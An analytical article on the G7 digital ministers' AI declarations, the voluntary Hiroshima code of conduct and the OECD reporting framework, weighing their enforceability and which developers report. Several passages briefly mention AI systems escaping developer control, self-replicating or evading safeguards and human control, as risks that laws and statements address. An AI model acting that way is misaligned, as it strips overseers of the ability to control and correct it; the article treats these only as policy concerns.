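# Criticism and assessment of the G7 digital ministers' AI declarations and voluntary code of conduct

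## What the G7 digital ministers have agreed on AI

The Group of Seven (G7) is a forum of seven rich democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The group has no formal powers, and its members use it mainly to coordinate policy and exchange views, as the Danish newspaper B.T. explained in *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). One member holds the presidency each year, hosts the meetings and shapes the agenda. Heads of government meet at an annual summit, while ministers for finance, foreign affairs, digital policy and other fields meet separately. The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group lists digital ministers' meetings going back to April 2016 in *G7/8 Digital Ministers Meetings*.

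The G7 digital ministers can agree on a common position, start working groups, promise to act at home and ask for help from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does policy research and sets standards for its mostly wealthy member states. As a group, they cannot pass laws, fine companies or order inspections. Binding rules have to come from national legislatures or the EU.

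A G7 leaders' statement carries the authority of the heads of government, who can use it to give ministers work. In their June 2025 statement on AI, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the leaders "task relevant Ministers" with exploring investment in AI for the public sector. A ministerial declaration has political but no legal force, and because all the digital ministers must agree to it, the least willing government limits what goes into it. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, acknowledged this limit after the Paris meeting of May 2026. She said it was "highly ambitious" to hope for firm and detailed American commitments on the energy and resources that AI consumes, and she counted it a success that Washington had agreed the issue needed discussion at all, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026).

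A chair's statement is even weaker, because the country holding the presidency summarises the discussion and the other members do not formally adopt the summary. One meeting can produce both adopted documents and chair's statements, so the difference is easy to miss. Japan's communications ministry marked which of the Paris outcomes were documents of the presidency when it listed them in *Ｇ７デジタル・技術大臣会合について* (2026).

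### The Hiroshima AI Process and its code

The G7 digital ministers discussed generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. They adopted an action plan to help members' different AI rules work together and, according to a summary by Japan's Cabinet Office, recognised an urgent need to take stock of generative AI. In May the G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, launched the Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative on advanced AI that led to nearly everything else described here.

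In their statement of 7 September 2023, the G7 digital ministers set out a plan with four parts: an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, guiding principles for everyone involved in AI, a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems, and a set of joint projects. The G7 issued the code on 30 October. On 1 December the ministers endorsed the package as a "comprehensive policy framework". Their statement that day (G7, 2023) presented it as the first international framework of principles and conduct rules for advanced AI and called on developers to commit to the code.

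The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, "the code" from here on, is eight pages of "voluntary guidance" for organisations that build the most advanced systems. Its drafters meant it to hold the ground for a time, "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". They left each jurisdiction free to apply it in its own way and promised to update it as the technology changed. In plain words, it calls on organisations to do 11 things:

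1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, before and after release, using internal and independent outside testing.
2. Watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them.
3. Publish what each significant new system can and cannot do, what people should and should not use it for, and how it fared in safety tests.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academics.
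5. Adopt, apply and disclose policies for governance, risk management and privacy.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, including for model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training, which anyone who steals them can use to run it).
7. Where technically feasible, use watermarks or similar means so that people can recognise AI-generated content.
8. Give priority to research on societal, safety and security risks, and to investment in reducing them.
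9. Give priority to AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges, such as the climate crisis, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Action 1 contains most of the material on extreme risk. It lists the dangers that testers should consider "as appropriate": help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; interference with critical infrastructure; models that copy themselves or train other models; bias and disinformation; and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". The list was far-sighted for October 2023, but it doesn't specify any test that a developer must run or any result that should stop a release. Action 9 is about what AI should be used for, and a company could follow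 it fully while doing nothing about safety.

### The reporting framework

In the code, the G7 also undertook to propose monitoring tools so that organisations would "stay accountable" for carrying out the actions. The ministers took this up in their declaration at Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March 2024. In line with that declaration, the G7's digital working group asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The overview came out on 15 October 2024, the day the ministers met again at Cernobbio. In their Cernobbio statement (2024), they reaffirmed their commitment to the Hiroshima outcomes and also addressed AI in public services, digital government and digital identity.

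What the OECD built is a public questionnaire. It opened on 7 February 2025, with 15 April as the date for first reports. The first version had 39 questions in seven themes, between two and eight to a theme, by the count of Brookings, the American think tank. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* sets out the themes:

- identifying and evaluating risk
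- managing risk and securing information
- transparency reporting on advanced systems
- organisational governance and the handling of incidents
- authenticating content and tracing its origin
- research and investment in safety
- advancing human and global interests

The questions are about an organisation's practices. Under the first theme, for instance, the organisation describes how it tests for risks and works with others to assess them. The G7 sets no minimum level of performance.

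The first version was for organisations that develop advanced AI systems and are based in an eligible jurisdiction. Participants had to answer every question, and the OECD published their answers in full. Those that also committed to the code could appear under a "HAIP brand" (short for Hiroshima AI Process), with their names and logos on the OECD's site. The OECD said that its staff would check only that an organisation came from an eligible jurisdiction, that it had answered all the questions and that its links worked. They would not assess the substance of the answers. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025), a law firm's briefing for companies, noted the same limit and said that the OECD invited organisations to update their reports every year.

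After a second pilot, the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, the day before the ministers met in Paris. It called the new version "streamlined" (OECD, 2026) and aimed it particularly at small and medium-sized firms. The larger change, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, is that the questionnaire is now open to organisations "across the AI value chain", including companies that deploy or supply advanced systems as well as those that develop them. Organisations can submit reports at any time, though the cut-off for the OECD's next analytical review is 1 September 2026. The questions still follow the code's 11 actions.

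The OECD now states more bluntly than before that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit before publishing it, and that they alone are responsible for the content. A report on the site is therefore a company's own account of itself. The wider entry rules also depart from the code's original purpose in 2023. The G7 wrote it for the small group of companies that make the most advanced systems, and a questionnaire that suits a small firm using someone else's model can attract many participants but none of those companies. The number of reporting organisations has grown from 19 in the first batch to 31 under version 2.0 in October 2026.

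Governments can join the Friends Group, which started in May 2024 for countries that declare support for the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process. Most of its members are outside the G7. The group had 66 members at its Tokyo meeting in March 2026, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By August it had 70 (69 countries and the EU). The Partners' Community, a companion body for companies and other organisations, grew from 38 members in March to 52 in October. This is considerable diplomatic reach for an initiative of seven governments. But a country that joins is not obliged to make its developers report, and most of these countries have no frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models.

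### From managing risk to promoting use

The ministers were interested in spreading AI before the change of government in Washington. At Trento in 2024 they backed a report on what helps and hinders AI adoption in small firms, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed among the main points of the declaration. In 2025 adoption became the main subject. The G7 leaders set this direction in June at their summit in Kananaskis, Canada, with a statement on "AI for Prosperity". The G7 Research Group counted 47 commitments in that statement, more than a third of the summit's total, and found that only eight of them recognised any risk. It judged the shift from AI's risks to its rewards to be deliberate.

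The ministers then met in Montréal on 8 and 9 December 2025. The UK government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025) lists the four themes of their declaration as AI for growth, quantum technologies, a resilient and competitive digital economy, and supply chain security. The G7 also issued the *Ministerial Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), a set of practical measures "to accelerate the use" of AI by small and medium-sized firms. In the Montréal declaration (2025), the ministers still spoke of reducing AI's negative side effects and respecting human rights, but in a passage about productivity and growth.

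The stated goal also changed, from "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in 2023 to "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI in the Montréal statement on small firms. The Paris declaration uses the same three adjectives as the Montréal statement. Dropping "safe" would be weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with the changes in the headings and commitments.

### Security returns in 2026

In the Paris declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7 (2026) ministers returned secure AI to the top of their priorities, followed by adoption by smaller firms, the resilience and resource use of the digital sector, and the protection of minors online. They recognised that AI systems may carry risks from design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and that malicious actors may misuse them for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They said their approach to these risks would be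 "pro-innovation". They also commended the revised reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process and welcomed the growth of its Friends Group. They promised only modest new work, in the form of discussions on making different methods of AI risk assessment easier to compare.

B.T. reported that in mid-June, just before the leaders' summit at Evian, the AI company Anthropic announced it was closing access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the US government required it to keep them from foreigners. At the summit, the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to such models. They also pledged closer coordination on the risks of advanced AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Founders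 and chief executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended a working session, which the G7 Research Group (2026) recorded as a first. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about creating an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

The digital ministers met again, online, on 20 October 2026, and France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI models. The Japanese communications ministry published a provisional translation, which Akinai 春夏冬 (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site, examined in detail in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The statement divides the risks into two groups. The first covers cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and the second covers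 misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Loss of control is the notable addition, as it does not appear in the Paris declaration. Every member had to accept that declaration, but this was a chair's statement, so it is unclear whether every member would have agreed to the phrase. France attributed even the view that frontier AI's risks are global by nature to its own presidency.

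The statement contains less that is new about what developers should do. The ministers discussed measures that providers of frontier models could take at every stage of development, including before and during deployment, to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks. This repeats action 1 of the code, from three years earlier, almost word for word. The part about governments is newer. According to the statement, they need a coordinated and convergent approach to understanding the risks and incidents of frontier models and sharing information about them. The ministers cite existing work for this: standards bodies, the OECD's working party on AI governance, an international network of AI testing institutes and the Hiroshima reporting framework. Developers and independent experts would cooperate voluntarily.

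The members also considered ways to strengthen their coordination, which now runs through four channels: the digital working group, a group of national cybersecurity agencies, a group of financial supervisors' cyber experts, and a cyber group under the foreign ministries. One option was a dedicated high-level group to connect them, including when a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI affects several fields at once. Akinai stresses that the ministers did not decide to create it. A separate Paris call for AI safety and security followed twenty days later, and the Prime Minister of Canada published it as a *Joint declaration* (2026).

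## Whether a non-binding and loosely worded code can constrain anyone

Critics who say that the G7's AI texts constrain no one may mean that companies are free to ignore the code, that governments are free to ignore their own declarations, or that the wording is too loose for anyone to prove a breach. These problems need different remedies, since a parliament could make the code compulsory without making it less vague, and more precise rules from the G7 could still be voluntary.

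### A code that companies may ignore

The argument that the code cannot constrain companies because it is voluntary has two premises: no company has a legal duty to follow the code, and a company without such a duty will follow a safety rule only when that suits it.

The code is not binding. Even the monitoring is voluntary, since the G7 asked for it only among "organizations choosing to implement" the code, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The word "must" appears once in the code, in a sentence about states and human rights law. For companies, the G7 mostly wrote "should" or "are encouraged to", even about obeying the law, which they already have to do. Under action 11, organisations "should also comply with applicable legal frameworks".

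The second premise is weaker, because a rule can gain force without a statute. Hiroki Habuka and David Socol de la Osa made this case in *Shaping Global AI Governance* (2024), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A company might adopt the code to prepare for future regulation. A customer could write it into a contract, which would legally bind the supplier to follow it. A court could consider the code when deciding who is liable for harm from an AI system. Legislators could copy it into a law or refer to it in one. Microsoft funded the report and stands to benefit from voluntary rules, but these are ordinary ways for such rules to gain force.

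In 2024 these were possibilities. The legal ones all depend on the code's wording, because a judge or customer can hold a developer to the code only if they can tell what the developer should have done.

### How loose the wording is

The word "appropriate" appears more than 30 times in the code's eight pages, in every action except the ninth. Some uses are harmless, such as "domains of appropriate use". Others let the company decide whether a request applies to it at all:

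- Action 1: developers "devote attention" to the listed dangers, even biological weapons, only "as appropriate".
- Action 2: they deal with vulnerabilities and, "where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse". Read literally, a developer should always fix a weakness but may choose whether to deal with an incident.
- Action 4: they share safety information with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate".
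- Action 5: they have processes to evaluate and reduce risks, "where feasible throughout the AI lifecycle".
- Action 7: they let users know that they are dealing with an AI system, "where possible and appropriate".

The G7 also did not define "advanced AI systems", so a company cannot be sure whether the code is meant for it. CSIS noted that governments had not settled on a criterion, such as training computing power or the size of the data set. The EU chose computing power for its AI Act, under which a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*).

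The G7 set no deadlines and named no test result that should stop a release. It came closest to a prohibition in the preamble, where it tells organisations not to develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The G7 did not define "substantial" or name anyone to judge whether a company's systems posed such risks. It encouraged companies to set up "self-assessment mechanisms".

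Still, a developer could clearly break at least one part of the code. Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for "all new significant releases", including the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a system misbehave). If a company launches its flagship model without any such report, everyone can see that it has not done what the G7 asked. It could defend itself only by arguing that the release was not significant.

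There is also a good reason for some of the vagueness. Setting a pass mark requires a reliable test, and Scholefield and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody yet knew how to build evaluations of AI models that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. They quoted the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, as saying that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Any numerical limit the G7 had set in 2023 would have been close to a guess. But the code could still have set deadlines and named the authority that should hear about an incident, because neither depends on the science of evaluation.

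A vague rule can also be useful if courts interpret it. Many legal systems require people to take "reasonable care", which is no more precise than the code's "appropriate measures", and courts have given the phrase a meaning over many cases. A precise rule can work without a court, because outsiders can spot a breach and embarrass the company. Most of the code's actions lack both a precise standard and a court to interpret them. This combination is a more serious weakness than voluntariness or vagueness alone.

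The G7's omissions matter for the same reason. In *The Gender Code*, Jelena Cupać (2025), a political scientist in Berlin, compared the main international AI texts and found that neither the code nor the guiding principles behind it mentions gender. She writes that readers have to infer it from general language on fairness, non-discrimination and harmful bias. She also found no explicit call for diversity in development teams. The EU's AI Act and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics both address gender directly. The G7 had done so before, too. By the count in Kirton's *G7 AI Governance* (2025), eight of the 24 AI commitments that G7 leaders made at Charlevoix in 2018 promoted gender equality. A conscientious developer would probably test for gender bias as a form of harmful bias, but one that did not could fairly reply that the G7 never asked for it.

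### When a developer discovers a serious incident

Suppose a developer learns that a model it has already released has escaped its control and caused major damage to property.

Under action 2 of the code, developers should "take appropriate action", and the G7 encourages them to keep "appropriate documentation" of reported incidents. Under action 4, they should "work towards" reporting incidents to other developers, governments, civil society and academics, while protecting intellectual property. Each developer decides what counts as an incident, whom to tell, how much to tell them and when, so it could report nothing for a year and still say that it was working towards reporting.

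In California, the same event is a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. The term also covers tampering that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The developer has 15 days from discovery to report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack. The attorney general may seek civil penalties, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*

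New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It cuts the time to 72 hours, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators reduced those sums from $10 million and $30 million to bring them closer to California's cap of $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The insurance publisher IRMI reports that private individuals cannot sue under the New York law.

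These laws have weaknesses too. Both states place extra duties on "large frontier developers", a status that starts at $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that line, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, and for the biggest developers it is negligible. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so the public may never see them. Action 4 of the code is broader as written, because a developer that followed it generously would also inform researchers and rival companies. But under either state law, a company that fails to report an incident within a fixed time is in breach, and a public official can sue it.

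### What the ministers commit themselves to do

Critics similarly complain that governments will do only what they had already planned, because the ministers' declarations create no legal duty.

The history of the reporting framework is evidence against this. At Trento in March 2024, the ministers undertook to "identify, develop, and introduce" tools for monitoring how organisations apply the code, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group. Twenty organisations in ten countries tried out the OECD's questionnaire that summer, and the OECD launched it within a year of the Trento declaration. No law required any of this, but the ministers had set a definite task and a capable body was available to carry it out.

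In the secure AI section of their May 2026 Paris declaration, the G7 ministers "acknowledge" the Hiroshima AI Process, "commend" its revised reporting framework and "note" that G7 work has strengthened their collective commitment (G7, 2026). Only three sentences are about what they will do next. They will start discussions on comparing methods of AI risk assessment and continue to align their efforts through projects such as an AI hub for African development, and they "plan to continue discussions" on detecting AI-generated content.

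The ministers make four more promises about AI elsewhere in the text, counting generously. They will make an AI readiness tool available to companies, help small firms to adopt AI, power AI "now and in the future", and "strive to identify" ways of limiting its side effects on energy and resources. Only the readiness tool would give outsiders something definite to check. None of the seven promises obliges a developer to do anything or specifies a sum of money or a date, although the talks on risk assessment should start before France's presidency ends in December.

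The declaration's passage on energy is an example of how disagreement can lead to loose wording. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that AI's energy impact was a sticking point with the United States, and that the final text covers it only as a matter of energy consumption. The copy on the University of Toronto's website still has two stray closing brackets in this passage, probably left over from drafting, when diplomats put brackets around words they have not yet agreed on.

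The G7 Research Group scores how far members keep promises made by their leaders, but not those made by their ministers. Each year its analysts choose about 20 commitments and search public sources for what each member has done. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance, and −1 for no compliance or for acting against the commitment. They convert the average into a percentage, so an average of 0 becomes 50%.

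Kirton, who directs the group, lists four scores for AI commitments up to 2023. Later scores come from the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) and the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026).

| Summit | What the leaders promised | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Retraining for workers | 75% | Kirton |
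| 2019 | Sharing of AI research and best practice | 100% | Kirton |
| 2021 | Winning partners for an open, human-centred approach to AI | 94% | Kirton |
| 2023 | Setting up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% | Kirton |
| 2024 | AI that supports equal opportunities at work | 94% | Rudolph and MacKellar |
| 2025 | Investment in AI adoption by small firms | 88% | van Nieuwstadt and Goheen |
| 2025 | AI for energy systems and supply chains | 88% | van Nieuwstadt and Goheen |

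The first four average 92%, compared with 78% for G7 commitments on all subjects. Kirton concluded that governments do at home what their leaders promise together at summits.

The scores are weaker evidence than they look. For the 2024 commitment, a member earned full marks with four "strong actions" of almost any relevant kind, such as funding research on the future of work or collaborating with universities. The analysts did not ask whether the government would have taken these actions without the G7. Members earned the perfect score for 2023 by starting the Hiroshima AI Process, which does not show whether any developer changed its conduct. In 2025, members scored lowest, at 31%, on one of the more specific promises, a roadmap with minimum criteria for trade in critical minerals. That is a single case, but it fits the suspicion that governments keep loose promises more easily because they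 have so many ways to do so.

### Calls for firmer rules

CAIDP argued for legislation in a statement to the G7 leaders on 2 June 2025. Its president, Merve Hickok, and founder, Marc Rotenberg, called the launch of the Hiroshima AI Process "critical progress" and the first company reports a meaningful step. But they said voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights", and asked for enforceable policies based on the same principles. They also wanted G7 members to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, ban uses of AI that violate human rights, and require the termination of systems that evade human control.

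Like OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, CAIDP belongs to the Partners' Community of the process. Membership gives it a reason to speak well of the process, so its criticism deserves more weight than its praise.

CSIS criticised the code's text, which it said "lacks specificity", and proposed a glossary, a standard format for transparency reports, a clear format for sharing incidents, common audit procedures, certification for high-risk systems, and redress for people whom AI harms. It also suggested extending the code from developers to companies that deploy AI. The OECD questionnaire has since partly met the proposal for a standard reporting format, and deployers can now answer it too. But in Paris the ministers commended a revised questionnaire rather than a revised code, and their declaration contains nothing on incident formats, certification, audits or redress.

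Scholefield and colleagues go much further, proposing a treaty under which models above a set amount of training computation would face mandatory audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause in development. Such a treaty would constrain frontier developers, but the necessary consent from governments could be hard to get, since they had trouble agreeing on a paragraph about electricity.

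### Whether voluntary reporting leads to mandatory rules

Defenders of the process first point to its speed. The G7 produced the code within six months of starting work. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the European Parliament approved it only in March 2024, as CSIS recounts. In 2023, the realistic alternative to a voluntary code was no common text. This defence was strong at the time, but it weakens each year because the G7 meant the code as a stopgap.

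*Diverging paths to AI governance*, by Callegari and Alaamer, two officials at the World Economic Forum, which is itself a member of the Partners' Community, argues that the Hiroshima AI Process lets different legal systems coexist. The EU regulates by level of risk, the UK leaves much to existing regulators, and the United States relies more on markets and voluntary frameworks. The paper adds that the process lets countries with young AI institutions align with shared principles before they regulate, and cites its use in discussions among South-East Asian states. This benefit is real, and the Friends Group is evidence of demand for it, but it depends on the loose wording. A text that committed every member to one definition, one deadline and one regulator would have had fewer signatories, possibly not even all seven G7 members.

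The most important defence of the code is that voluntary reporting can lead to compulsory reporting. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened with climate change. At first, companies reported their emissions and climate risks inconsistently. Researchers collected the reports and identified the gaps, an international task force issued common recommendations in 2017, and regulators later built them into mandatory standards. The paper places AI at the start of the same path and describes the Hiroshima framework as an initial attempt at standardisation, but one that is "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

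They also cite a 2021 study by Downar and others of a United Kingdom rule that made listed companies report emissions in their annual reports. Those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, a comparison that helps separate the rule's effect from any wider decline. The rule set no limit on emissions, so the result suggests that a duty to report can by itself change what companies do.

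For the G7, this is encouraging evidence for mandatory reporting but offers little support for the voluntary kind, since the measured fall in emissions came with a legal requirement. The British requirement dates from 2013, four years before the task force's recommendations, so it did not grow out of that voluntary framework. Emissions are also reported in tonnes, which investors can compare across companies and years, while answers about how a company manages AI risk are written in prose. A government that made the OECD questionnaire compulsory without making the answers comparable might get a much smaller effect.

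Companies that choose what to disclose also tend to leave out awkward subjects. Saeri and colleagues found that 32 of the world's 100 largest listed companies did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. The sample excludes several leading developers because they were not publicly listed, so the figures describe large companies in general better than they describe frontier AI companies.

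Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* called the reporting framework a valuable way to gather information but not "an accountable framework", and urged the G7 to press states to make submissions mandatory. Governments could do this by law, or make reporting a condition of public contracts and funding. The ministers did neither in Paris, but recognised efforts to "broaden participation", which remains voluntary for companies.

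## Which companies report, and what their reports reveal

The first version of the reporting framework received 19 reports in its first batch in spring 2025 and had 25 by the end of that year. Version 2.0 started with 31 reports on 2 October 2026 and had 35 by 30 November, according to the OECD's list. In all, 44 organisations have reported at least once.

Sixteen of the 25 first-round organisations reported again for version 2.0, assuming that an American entry with no legible name is Google, which the OECD named among the first reporters in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The other nine did not: Amazon, SoftBank, ABEJA, Preferred Networks, AI21 Labs, KYP.ai, Milestone, West Lake and TELUS Digital, although TELUS Digital's parent company did.

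| Country | First version | Version 2.0, to 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Other countries | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Version 2.0 drew ten more reports than the first version, matching the number of French organisations that reported, all of them new. They probably joined because France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch. Italy held the presidency in 2024, when the OECD was designing the questionnaire, but no Italian organisation has reported. No British organisation has reported either, although Google's AI laboratory DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

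Many of the newcomers are small, or have little to do with building AI models. They include the freelance marketplace Malt, a consultancy called EuroAIGuard Conseil, and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Fayston Preparatory School, in Korea, has reported under both versions.

Many kinds of companies can report because the OECD defines "advanced AI systems" very broadly, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues explain in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), a study from Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group. The definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which would include a spam filter.

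### Which frontier developers take part

Several leading developers do report, so the complaint that few of them do is only partly right. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have reported under both versions, and the Canadian developer Cohere joined them in October 2026. Amazon reported under the first version but has not yet done so under the second, so the number of frontier developers reporting has stayed at five, on a generous count. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral AI and all the Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not reported.

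The Chinese companies could not report. Under the first version's rules, an organisation had to come from a member country of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, or from a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, and the OECD kept a jurisdiction test when it piloted version 2.0. Bogen and colleagues found that the rule also excluded organisations from as many as 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, even though their governments had declared support for the process.

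Meta, xAI and Mistral face no such obstacle and have so far chosen not to report. Mistral promised in May 2026 to submit a report, but neither Meta nor xAI is on the OECD's list of organisations that pledged to do so.

The companies that don't submit reports also disclose less in general. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies on their safety practices. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-. Meta came next with a D+, followed by xAI with a D and Mistral with a D-.

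Hiroshima reporting was one of the ten indicators in that category, which also included publishing system prompts (a company's standing instructions to its model) and notifying governments of serious incidents. Reporting may have raised the top three grades a little, but nobody can tell by how much because the experts graded whole categories and chose their own weights. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, four months before the first version 2.0 reports came out.

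Even so, the grades suggest the framework mostly attracts developers that already publish a good deal. Outsiders would probably learn more from a report by xAI or Mistral than from another by Anthropic.

### The ministers' claim of broader engagement

In their Paris declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7 ministers cited "significantly broader private sector engagement" in the reporting framework. The number of organisations that had published reports had grown by six in about a year. According to CAIDP, the total was 25 on 4 May, and the OECD's list has no new reports between then and October.

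The ministers may have been thinking of pledges, since the OECD had announced the day before that more than 50 companies had promised to complete the new questionnaire. There was some reason to trust such promises. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that committed in February 2025, and all 13 later reported, though Amazon took until the end of October.

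Organisations that made pledges in 2026 have been less reliable so far. Of those the OECD named in May, about 20 had reported by 30 November and 35 had not. The 35 include Amazon, SoftBank, Mistral, the consulting firm Capgemini and the online retailer Zalando. All 35 can still report, but they have missed the cut-off for the OECD's next review.

The ministers' claim was closer to the truth by late November than when they made it, because version 2.0 had drawn 40% more reports than the first version, from a wider range of organisations. However, participation had not broadened among frontier developers.

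### What the first reports contain

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available in late November 2025. They also collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework, civil society representatives, and staff at major developers and deployers. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers may not represent the wider AI community. About half the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. The findings about the reports are more reliable because anyone can check them against the same documents.

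The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten described both these and particular models, and one focused on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest combined the two roles or took another approach. These differences make the reports hard to compare, even on basic points.

About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other pages, sometimes instead of answering the question. If a company later changes or deletes a linked page, readers won't know what it originally disclosed.

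The answers also gave little evidence of how well the practices worked. Companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most did not separate what they were already doing from what they were planning or trying out. They tended to say that they had policies on privacy without explaining, for example, how they obscured personal details in training data. Some of the large model developers, which had the staff to answer in depth, gave less detail than smaller firms and referred readers to documents they had already published.

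Part of the fault lies with the questions, which a company could answer in full without giving any test results. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first version of the questionnaire, has 39 questions, 14 of which begin "Does your organization". The OECD asked whether organisations used metrics to evaluate risk and "with what caveats", but not what the metrics showed. It also asked how they tested whether a system was fit to leave development, and whether their public documents included the results.

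Bogen and colleagues also found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped shape the questionnaire had completed it. Few outsiders knew the framework better than these organisations, so lack of awareness cannot explain why most had not reported.

The study discloses ties to companies it assesses. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give unrestricted funding to Brookings, and one author, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. The authors also thank an Amanda Craig for feedback. An OECD press release from September 2025 quotes a Microsoft policy director of the same name praising the framework.

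These ties do not appear to have softened the findings, which are unflattering to large developers, but they could have had more influence on the recommendations. The authors call for clearer guidance, some quantitative measures and more openness about audits, and suggest that governments consider good reports when buying AI systems. They do not propose making reports or audits compulsory.

### More favourable readings, and the objection to scoring

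The OECD took a more positive view. In September 2025 it published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito's analysis of the first 20 reports. The OECD now describes the analysis on its website as covering all 25 first-version reports, but the last five arrived after it was published.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis, describes several layers of protection, including secure test environments, gradual release, data filtering and checks on model outputs. Developers of highly capable models reported capability thresholds at which they add further safeguards. The summary also covers weaknesses: few organisations beyond the largest used watermarks or similar tools; suppliers to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts; and organisations engaged less with civil society than with academics and governments.

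The OECD and Bogen and colleagues largely agree on the reports' comparability. The OECD accepted that its broad definition of advanced AI sometimes made reports hard to compare, and participants asked for more structured answers. The two differ in how much weight they give to companies' own statements. The OECD announced that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure", but the reports can show only that developers say they are taking such steps.

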